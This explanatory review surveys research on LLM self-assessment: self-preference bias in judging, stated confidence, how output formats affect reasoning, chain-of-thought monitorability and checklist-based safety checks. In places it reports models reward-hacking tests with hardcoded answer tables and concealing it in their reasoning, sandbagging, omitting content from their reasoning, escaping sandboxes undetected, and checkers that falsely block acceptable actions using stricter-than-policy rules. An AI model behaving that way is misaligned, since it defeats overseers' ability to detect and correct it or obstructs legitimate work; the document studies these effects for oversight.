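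When no program can check the criteria, the bias can change how models rank. On HealthBench's medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4 to 5 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama 4 Scout's bonus was under 3 points, and Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear bias. These figures use the majority vote of five judges as the correct verdict, so they are less certain than the coding results. The bias was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for criteria on accuracy.

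A panel of judges reduces the problem. When five models from different families voted on the coding tests, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4.2. But a panel's verdict is no longer a self-assessment, and part of the benefit came from including better judges.

### Stating confidence

Models have more to report when a template asks how confident they are in a particular answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in the same reply. When one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 96% of the time for DeepSeek and 94% for Claude (an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94, where guessing gives 0.50). DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so the exact figures are uncertain.

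Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. In one version, they asked how likely the answer was to be wrong and subtracted the result from 100%. Scores moved by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. Such small changes can still matter if a developer uses the score to decide which answers to show without review. With a cut-off at 80%, rewording the question changed that decision for 4% to 9% of the answers.

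Small models are far less consistent. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three templates on five Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. One asked for a number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The correlations between the templates were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The researchers had required at least 0.60 to treat the templates as measures of the same thing.

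The models' stated confidence was often inconsistent with their decisions to answer or pass. Under the scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right expects p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% confident should therefore answer. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but when given the choice, they passed in 27% of those cases. Nearly all their confidence ratings were high, so the ratings could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

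*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found more stability. Its robustness score for stated confidence averaged 0.91 when the researchers varied the request for confidence and 0.99 when they varied the request for the answer. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less robust, especially when choosing from a list of verbal labels. Together with Meyer and colleagues' results, this suggests that larger models give steadier numbers, though the experiments used different questions and measures.

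Irrelevant wording can also raise a model's stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that short approving, critical or irrelevant remarks before the question raised the stated confidence of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Instructing the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities changed neither the average confidence nor its correlation with those probabilities, so a template that includes such an instruction may not get a more careful estimate.

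### Whose answer is it?

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question and an answer, placing the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's. The answer was the same both times, so a gap in the model's knowledge can't explain any difference in confidence.

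All six models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average gap was 18 percentage points when they stated their confidence as a percentage and 27 when they chose one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". When the researchers used the probability the model gave to the word "true" instead of a stated rating, the gap was 16 points. The choice of scale on a form can therefore affect how much a model overrates itself. The gap also varied between models. On the scale of labels, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

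Presenting the answer as the user's also brought confidence closer to accuracy. This remedy is easy to apply and agrees with Tsui's results on error correction. But the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented all four options of each multiple-choice question in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The same remedy could make a model that is usually right underconfident.

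### When a second look helps

A developer can also ask the model to judge its answer in a separate step and use the probability it gives to "true" as a confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this score with one that takes less computation, the average probability the model had given to the words of its chosen answer. The test used five older models with at most 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

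On difficult science questions, the second look helped three of the five models a great deal. For Qwen-7B, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.89. Among the half of its answers with the highest confidence, 36% were wrong when confidence came from the signal that takes less compute, and 12% were wrong when it came from the second look.

The results were much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B improved only from 0.59 to 0.67, while a different one-step signal, the total probability of the whole answer, reached 0.74. TinyLlama fell from 0.56 to 0.36, meaning it usually assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. The prompt's wording also mattered more. Describing the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.55 to 0.62, but made almost no difference on the science questions.

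A likely explanation, which Phalod offers only as an interpretation, is that a model can detect a slip in its reasoning but not a falsehood it treats as true. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the experiment can't confirm this. Meyer and colleagues saw something similar when they had each model answer the same questions three more times. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight recurred in all three repeats, so those answers were reliable in the statistical sense but wrong.

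For Ghosh and colleagues' small models, however, agreement among ten answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Meyer and colleagues' stronger models, stated confidence clearly beat agreement with three further answers. The number of repeats may explain some of this difference, but stronger models also seem to have more information about their own uncertainty that a simple question can bring out.

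### Which fields are worth including

A confidence field is worth including for a strong model answering factual questions. The developer should keep the field's wording fixed and choose any threshold by testing that wording on questions with known answers, because a threshold that works for one wording may not work for another. The field will be least useful where the model is most likely to hold a false belief.

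Fields that ask for a grade can work when the model can redo the check, for instance by recalculating a result. Even a very accurate judge may pass many of its own failures, so a developer should separately measure how often it does. If the rate is high, a different model or a program should fill in the field.

A template can elicit very little useful information by asking a model to forecast its own conduct. If the developer has no measurements, asking the model to predict the behavior of capable AI agents in general is at least as accurate as asking about its own, and produces less understatement. A developer that has measurements should enter them in the form instead of asking the model.

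## Does a required format help or harm the chain of thought?

A model that fills in a form while working on a problem may reason worse than one that writes freely. The form may also affect how much an overseer, such as a developer checking for signs of cheating, can learn from the chain of thought. It may affect the two differently, because a model may reach the right answer and still give a misleading account of how it did so.

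### How a decoder enforces a format

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format and scales up the others until they add up to 100%:

new probability = old probability / total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose a model has given a wrong answer and a form includes the question "Is the answer correct?" If its reply is unrestricted, the model would begin with "Yes" 50% of the time, "No" 20% of the time, and "Let", as in "Let me recalculate", 30% of the time. If the form allows only "Yes" or "No", their probabilities rise to 71% and 29%.

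An immediate "No" is now more likely, but the model can no longer recalculate. If recalculating would lead it to "No" nine times out of ten, it would reach the right verdict 47% of the time without the constraint (20% plus nine tenths of 30%) but only 29% of the time with it. The constraint would not cause this harm if it took effect after the recalculation.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general result about this. If the reasoning before the answer stays the same and the format allows the correct answer, then

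probability of the correct answer with the constraint = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step of writing the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. In the example, Z is 0.7 and the probability of an immediate "No" rises from 0.20 to 0.29. When the format also restricts the reasoning, it can make the correct answer more or less likely.

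Their experiments with open models are consistent with the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Forcing the extracted answer to follow the format and have exactly four letters raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for each of six models. More of the benefit came from ruling out impossible answers than from tidier formatting. A self-assessment field limited to "yes" or "no" can't help in this way, because it rules out neither verdict.

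*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports an apparent exception. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON, a notation that labels each field so that programs can read it. The model got 91.5% of the entries right when it was only told to use JSON, but 48.0% when the decoder enforced the fields. Every entry had a valid format either way. In one entry, the model booked 180 minutes for a meeting that the user wanted to last 30, an error that a calendar program would accept.

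If the decoder had allowed the first set of entries exactly as the model wrote them, it would have blocked nothing and the results should have been the same. It probably required a different order or spacing of the fields, or the prompts differed. Either way, two versions of what looks like the same form can produce very different answers.

### Asking for a format costs more than enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered freely, in a requested format such as JSON, or in the same format enforced by constrained decoding.

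Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect already appeared when the prompt only asked for the format. A better decoder could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

Asking for a format seems to change how much the models write. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most, in either direction.

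Formats can also make prose worse, which matters for written critiques. When five models had to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, GPT-5.2 scored the quality of their writing about 5 to 16 points lower out of 100. The scores stayed low after the researchers removed the commands, so the commands alone don't explain the drop.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when asked for a format, whereas the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether training on structured output or some more general improvement explains the difference. Three models are too few to show that the problem has gone away.

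One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, still failed badly under enforcement. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the decoder forced it to use XML, another notation with labelled fields. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of doing the calculation. It didn't have this problem with JSON, perhaps because its training on structured output had concentrated on that format. A program that checked only whether the fields were filled would have accepted the placeholders, as it would have accepted the diagnoses from Zhou's enforced template.

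### When the form asks for too much

The size of the form matters too. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used a long JSON form, similar to many self-assessment templates, with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, a step-by-step solution with checks, and the final answer. The control prompt required the same content in ordinary prose, to separate any loss due to the demand for detail from any loss due to the format.

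These are the average results of three runs on 100 hard competition problems in mathematics.

| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan concludes that filling in a form competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. Only a model with capacity to spare can do both.

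Haiku's result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the token limit caused most of its drop in accuracy. The experiment limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached that limit on 49% of the problems with the JSON form. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy with the form was 84.0%, higher than the 80.7% it scored with the prose prompt under the shorter limit. GPT-4o mini is a better example because it never reached the limit, and its accuracy still fell 28 points with the form, about 19 points more than with the prose prompt.

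Sonnet's result with the long form is also in some doubt. In a later repeat, the model scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service. But Sonnet's results in the other conditions stayed the same, and a general change in the service should have affected those too. The claim that strong models can handle long forms without loss therefore needs another test.

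An even stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from a mathematics competition. The difference of seven problems could be due to chance.

Shorter forms did much less harm. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o mini 58.3%, about the same as with free reasoning. Removing the reasoning field sharply lowered some models' scores. GPT-4o scored 56.3% when it reasoned freely, 58.7% with the two-field form and 17.0% when the form had room only for the answer. In a self-assessment, a form with only a score field could do similar harm if the model has nowhere else to work out the score.

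### Forms that improve reasoning

Some formats improve a model's reasoning by stopping it from answering too early. On logic puzzles in Lee and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-form answers. A form with a reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form answers with a table of results, filled in before it had worked through the clues. The JSON form put the reasoning first, and accuracy rose.

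The same form can help in one subject and hurt in another. In one of Fan's tests, the long form raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on law questions and lowered it by 13 on physics questions. Going through the options one at a time helps with many legal questions, but a physics problem usually needs a series of steps that build on each other. The test had 100 questions per subject and was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

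Fixed openings also have mixed effects. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped on mathematics problems but lowered one model's accuracy on a recent competition by 6.6%. A developer usually can't know in advance which approach will lead a model to the right answer, so a detailed form may rule out good approaches along with bad ones.

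### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to use the format. Fan asked models to think in ordinary language and then put the result into the long JSON form. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% (89.0% with free reasoning), and GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7% (59.6% with free reasoning). The instruction itself may have helped a little, since GPT-4o did better this way than with free reasoning.

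Lee and colleagues made two requests, one for a free-form answer and one to reformat it. This was significantly better than a single formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in only two. Letting a model think in a hidden scratchpad before it filled in the form was better in 43 comparisons and worse in 11. The two-request method roughly doubles the number of tokens, which can make it too slow or expensive for some uses.

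Another method needs only one request. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, the model writes freely until it produces a chosen token, such as the one that would normally end its response. The decoder then switches on and makes the model write its final answer in JSON. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when its whole response had to be in JSON and 77.9% with this method. The gain for Gemma 2 9B was much smaller, from 84.2% to 86.9%.

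The method guarantees a readable answer but doesn't check the reasoning, as its own example shows. In a puzzle about dancers who swap partners, the model correctly answered, in valid JSON, that Bob ended up with Helga. But some of its reasoning was false. It wrote that Bob got Lola in a swap with Eve, although Eve had been dancing with Sam, and its last step had Claire dancing with Helga too.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

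A false step like that matters a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what the model is doing, though it matters little to someone who only wants the answer. Reading the reasoning for this purpose is useful because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

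For this to work, the written reasoning must be both faithful and monitorable, which are separate properties. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning step as faithful if it reflects the computation inside the model that produces the answer. It defines a behaviour as monitorable if a particular monitor, either a person or another model, can detect it in new cases from the model's reasoning or response better than a simple baseline can. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" more broadly, to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

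A monitor can fail even when some evidence indicates that the reasoning is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in code. When they changed the model's internal activity along a direction linked to one of its stated steps, its verdict changed on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes. This suggests that the step had some influence on the answer.

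A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but it agreed with human experts only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek's false claim that null characters, which mark the end of a text, could make the program reserve too little memory. The claim was false because every function involved stops at the same null character.

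When a stricter rubric required the jury to quote code as evidence for each condition of a flaw, the jury called almost no analysis correct. Its errors shifted from accepting wrong analyses to rejecting correct ones. Shi and colleagues' rubric template also made the judge of bug fixes stricter, but it somewhat improved the judge's agreement with the engineers.

A monitor can also succeed without any evidence that the reasoning is faithful. In another test, the prompt claimed that an expert supported a wrong option, which led DeepSeek to change some answers. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into changed and unchanged. A rule based only on the final answers would have done equally well, so the result doesn't show that the monitor needed the reasoning. DeepSeek mentioned the expert in 73% of the selected cases, which shows that it processed the claim in those cases, but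 not how the claim affected its answers.

Developers would therefore need to test a heading such as "What influenced this answer?" for both faithfulness and monitorability. They could test faithfulness by adding or removing an influence and checking whether the model's entry under the heading changes when its answer does. They could test monitorability by comparing how often a monitor catches the influence with and without the entry.

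*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. One is that the monitor catches the harm, and clear headings won't help much if the monitor is too weak to judge the text under them.

The headings also have to cover the right information. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring for influence (why a model gave an answer) from monitoring for process (what steps it took). Fan's long form covers process, so a model could complete every field accurately without mentioning that a hint from the user had determined the answer.

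### What the text under a heading records

When a model thinks in a scratchpad before it fills in a form, the form seems to have little effect on the thinking. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the length of the scratchpad depended mostly on the question, and at most about 3% of its sentences mentioned the format. This helps explain why the scratchpad protects accuracy.

It also means that the model fills in the form's "reasoning" field after doing most of its reasoning. The entry describes work the model has already done, and it can leave out a false start or a shortcut. The separation that is best for accuracy therefore makes the form weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. An overseer who wants that evidence should keep the scratchpad as well as the form.

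Without a scratchpad, the text in the form may be the only reasoning the model writes, and it can be incomplete. Fan examined 81 problems that three models had solved when answering freely but got wrong with the long form. In 30 of them, the main fault was missing reasoning, though the token limit may explain some of Haiku's cases. The models in Yin's experiment likewise wrote every required section but almost never did the checks.

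None of this proves that models usually invent the text they write under a heading. A model may use a required section to reach its answer, as OLMo seems to have done on the logic puzzles. The practical test is whether the answer depends on the section's contents.

### Training answers to depend on the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this idea into three requirements. Faithful reasoning should be

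- sufficient, so that someone who sees only the reasoning can predict the answer
- complete, so that the prompt gives no further help in predicting the answer once the reasoning is known
- necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning that H(answer | reasoning) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the reasoning provides, meaning that I(prompt; answer | reasoning) is close to zero. Whether the reasoning is necessary can't be determined from the text alone, because testing this requires an experiment that alters the reasoning.

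A completed form can still fail all of these requirements. For instance, if a hint in the prompt determines the answer and the model leaves it out of the form, the reasoning is incomplete.

Jia and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness through training, without requiring headings. They kept the ordinary reward for correct answers but changed how the model learns from it. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens directly contribute to updates to the model's parameters. This favours reaching the answer through the written reasoning over taking shortcuts straight from the prompt.

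In one test, arithmetic problems came with a guess from "a Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. A model with ordinary training increasingly followed the guess, even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned the guess. The new methods made the model mention it much more often. The most consistent method also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing tables of the expected answers, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. With three of the four new methods, the reasoning revealed it far more often, but the models kept cheating.

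The benefit carried over to a kind of hint absent from training. A model trained on ordinary mathematics problems still followed wrong hints about as often as before, but in about 90% of those cases its reasoning reflected the hint. The models were small (1 to 12 billion parameters), so the method may work differently in frontier models, but the results show that training can change how much is revealed in a model's reasoning without a change in format.

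### Rules about how to think

A developer could also require headings in the chain of thought itself. This would work only if the model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, an ability researchers call controllability. OpenAI found that models are surprisingly bad at this. It considers that good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide misconduct from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, while further training and longer thinking reduced it.

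The models that would follow a template's headings most reliably might therefore also be the ones best able to write a misleading chain of thought, but obedience to a format isn't a reliable warning sign. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared how well 12 models obeyed various instructions about their reasoning with how easily they could be monitored in six evaluations. In one, for example, a monitor had to tell from the reasoning alone whether a model had been told to give wrong answers on purpose. The relationship between obedience and monitorability varied with the instruction and the evaluation.

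Those correlations are across different models, so they don't show how adding headings would change one model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested how format affects accuracy, as did Fan. Jia and colleagues tested how training affects what the reasoning reveals. None of these experiments shows whether headings would help a monitor catch more misconduct.

### Models that need to write less

The answer may depend on the model generation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

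Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to a 凤凰网 news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competitor in school mathematics about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes.

A required heading can make a model write out reasoning for a problem it could solve without writing, but its answer may not depend on that text. The reasoning would then fail Jia and colleagues' test of necessity, however well organised it looked.

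Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But they suggest that OpenAI's reassuring finding that models have poor control over their chain of thought is becoming less true.

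Monitoring only a model's actions is not an adequate substitute for monitoring its reasoning as well. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version lacked its safeguards but still refused in 64% of the runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

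Because the chain of thought is still useful, developers should be careful about rewarding a format inside it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors and accidental grading of the reasoning among the possible causes of lost monitorability. If developers rewarded well-filled headings in the reasoning, they would be grading it on purpose. They can avoid this by requesting the structured assessment after the reasoning and scoring only the assessment, as OpenAI does with confessions. Some risk remains, because the same model writes both texts and training on one can affect the other.

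## Do checklists improve a model's safety checks?

A safety check decides whether to allow a model's proposed answer or action, send it back for revision or block it. It can err by allowing something that breaks the rules (a false pass) or by stopping something acceptable (a false block). A check that blocks everything has no false passes, so a high catch rate is little evidence that a check is good unless the rate of false blocks is also known. If the model can revise and try again, a false block may only add an extra turn.

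### From written principles to checks on actions

In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the text of written safety policies before it answers. In both methods, the model reasons freely about a rule rather than filling in a form.

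Models now also act as agents that change bookings or edit files, and developers have started to check the agents' work before it takes effect. In a comparison of checks for coding agents, Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers add checks that run when the agent tries to finish, and that OpenAI's Codex reviews its own work.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a more structured system, JevAct. A model first turns a company's policy into yes/no questions and small programs. Whenever an agent proposes an action that would change a record, the programs check facts such as dates and amounts, and a separate model answers the questions about the conversation. If the action fails these checks, the agent gets the reasons and can revise it. After two revisions the next proposal goes through unchecked, so a bad action can still go ahead.

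### The arithmetic of a strict checklist

A strict checklist blocks an action if any item fails. If each of n items wrongly fails an acceptable action with probability e, and the errors are independent, then

share of acceptable actions blocked = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If eight items each wrongly fail 5% of the time, the checklist blocks 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of acceptable actions. For the checklist to block only 5% of acceptable actions, each item could wrongly fail no more than about 0.6% of the time.

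This figure depends heavily on how the errors are correlated. Suppose they all occur in the one conversation in ten that is hard to follow, and each item wrongly fails half the time there. Each item still has a 5% error rate, but the checklist blocks only about 10% of acceptable actions. It would block 5% if the items always failed together, and 40% if no two ever failed on the same action.

Correlation between checklist items' errors is less desirable when the errors are misses. Two items that each catch 70% of cases of a certain violation together catch 91% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same cases.

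A developer could instead require two failed items before blocking an action. If the items' errors are independent, this reduces false blocks from 34% to about 6%, but it also misses more real violations. Suppose an action breaks one rule, and the item for that rule detects the violation 80% of the time. A checklist that blocks on any failure stops the action 86% of the time, slightly more than 80% because other items sometimes fail by mistake. Requiring two failures stops it only 25% of the time. One serious violation is usually reason enough to stop an action, so improving the items is better than requiring two failures.

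JevAct has 12 to 21 questions for each type of action in its airline test. If each question had an independent 5% chance of a wrong "no", and a single "no" blocked an action, the system would block between 46% and 66% of acceptable actions. It therefore counts an answer as "no" only when the checking model gives "yes" a probability of at most 5%. It also drops any question that more than 10% of the example actions fail, which removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. This filter doesn't use information on which actions were correct, so it may drop questions that catch common mistakes as well as questions that are too strict.

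### A strict checklist against an advisory one

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested both kinds of checklist on simulated conversations with airline customers. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the 50 tasks and carry it out in the other 26, after steps such as getting the customer's confirmation. The checker is a separate call to the same model as the agent. It reads the whole conversation, marks each checklist item as met or not met, and either passes the action or blocks it with advice on what to do next.

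In the strict version, the checker sees the checklist but not the policy, and any unmet item blocks the action. In the advisory version, it also sees the policy text, which takes priority, and an unmet item doesn't automatically block the action. These are the results with GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker.

| What the checker sees | Actions caught on forbidden requests | Share of all actions blocked | Success on permitted requests |
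|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text only | 5 of 10 | 59.0% | 26.0% |
| Strict checklist only | All | 60.1% | 28.8% |
| Policy text and advisory checklist | 14 of 14 | 44.1% | 44.2% |

The advisory version was as good at catching forbidden actions and interfered less with permitted ones. It still blocked 95 of the 233 actions (41%) the agent attempted on permitted requests. Some of these blocks were correct, since an agent may try to change a booking before the customer has confirmed the change.

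Kang and colleagues credit the policy text with the improvement, because it helps the checker identify items that don't apply. But they also changed the rule for blocking, which could account for much of the difference. Giving the checker the policy text in both versions would separate the two effects.

The advisory version mainly improved refusals compared with having no checker. GPT 5.4 handled 18 of the 24 forbidden requests correctly in all four trials without a checker and all 24 with one. It handled 5 of the 26 permitted requests correctly in all four trials, with or without the checker. Across all 50 tasks, the share that succeeded in every trial rose from 46% to 58%. That share also rose by 12 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, entirely through refusals, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where two of the three extra successes were on permitted requests.

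Kang and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 review its own pending actions with the same policy and checklist. It succeeded every time on 50% of tasks, compared with 58% with the separate checker, and handled 20 of the 24 forbidden requests correctly. Both setups used the same policy and checklist, so the separate checker's advantage probably comes from its fresh context and its ability to block actions. The gap is only four tasks, though, and they made this comparison with one model.

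### When the checklist itself is wrong

Some of PolicyGuard's false blocks had a more systematic cause than the random failures assumed in the arithmetic above. With Gemini as agent and checker, one customer clearly agreed to both the changes and the payment, but the checker rejected the reply because it was a full sentence instead of the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in one of four trials with the checker and in all four without it. In another case, the checker required the agent to offer insurance again, with its cost and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it.

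A badly worded checklist item can make the checker reject every acceptable action of a certain kind, and trying again may not help. A model wrote PolicyGuard's checklist from the airline's policy, and Kang and colleagues compared the two by hand. Five of the 48 items were stricter than the policy, and two of those had no basis in it. The checklist fully covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements, partly covered eight and left out one, a ban on changing the cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip. Comparing a checklist with its source takes little effort and finds errors that rerunning the same checker would repeat.

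### How well agents check their own work

Coding agents can check their work by running tests as well as by reading and writing text. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They identified the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and graded it with the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the grade with what the agent's own checks had shown.

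The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although the basic instructions didn't call for it. Yin's models almost never did the checks in their seven-step protocol, but they had no way to run anything. Zhang and colleagues found that agents rarely checked their work after a turn in which they edited files, but many of those edits came before they had a complete solution to check.

The agent's own checks found only 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A clean result was much less informative, because only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. This was partly because most first solutions were wrong. Of 100 typical first solutions, about 32 were right and 68 wrong, and the checks passed about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones.

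The better models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B detected 72%. But GPT-5.5 solved far more problems on the first attempt, so its remaining errors were probably harder to spot. It repaired 75% of the errors it detected, compared with 25% for the Qwen model.

Luo and colleagues counted a check even if it covered only one requirement, so their figures don't measure how much of each task the agents checked. In some of Zhang and colleagues' cases, agents checked only part of the task. After a reminder to check its work, one agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word changes that the task didn't allow. Another confirmed that its faster database query gave the right output, but not that it was fast enough. A checklist with an item for each stated requirement might have caught both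 errors, provided the agents tested every item.

### What improved the checks

Luo and colleagues improved the agents by training them, without a checklist. A smaller model worked until it had a complete solution, and then a stronger model tested the solution, repaired any errors and tested it again. They kept the successful runs and trained the smaller model to imitate the stronger model's part. The share of tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points for the three models they trained.

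Training the same models on complete runs by the stronger model raised the share by only 1 to 9 points and made all three worse on a different coding benchmark. A model seems to learn more about checking when the examples start from mistakes like its own. Better checking and repair accounted for somewhat more than half of the gain from the new method, and the rest came from better first solutions.

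A separate reviewer also helped. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a cheaper model started with a fresh context, ran its own tests on the finished work and sent its findings back to the agent. Four versions of this setup raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, and added at most 25% to the cost. Asking the agent to recheck its own work before finishing had average effects ranging from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points, and the versions that rejected its first attempt to finish cost about 50% to 75% more. In one task, the agent had tested its search pattern and declared it finished, but the reviewer found that it missed a line with the date before the network address. The agent then fixed the pattern.

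### Self-critique in a tutoring system

A check can also consist of a single question. *Beyond the Hint* (Burleigh, Han and DiCerbo, 2025) describes a Khan Academy chatbot that asks students to explain their mathematics. The chatbot should not reveal the ideas it is testing. For example, if a student solves 1.5x = 3 by dividing, it shouldn't ask how dividing undoes the multiplication. In the self-critique version, a critic step checks each reply for such hints and writes a replacement for any reply that contains one.

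In conversations with a simulated student, self-critique reduced the share of replies with improper hints from 65.9% to 6.1%. The reduction was smaller at 350 points taken from real students' conversations, where the share fell from 27.4% in the original replies to 6.9% with GPT-5-mini, 9.4% with GPT-4.1 and 20.9% with GPT-4o.

The simulated test was more favourable to self-critique in two ways. Burleigh and colleagues told the simulated students to press for help and kept only the 179 situations in which the chatbot had given a hint at least once in ten attempts. The critic also used the same definition of a hint as the model that judged the results, so any hints it failed to remove may have been ones the judge would also miss.

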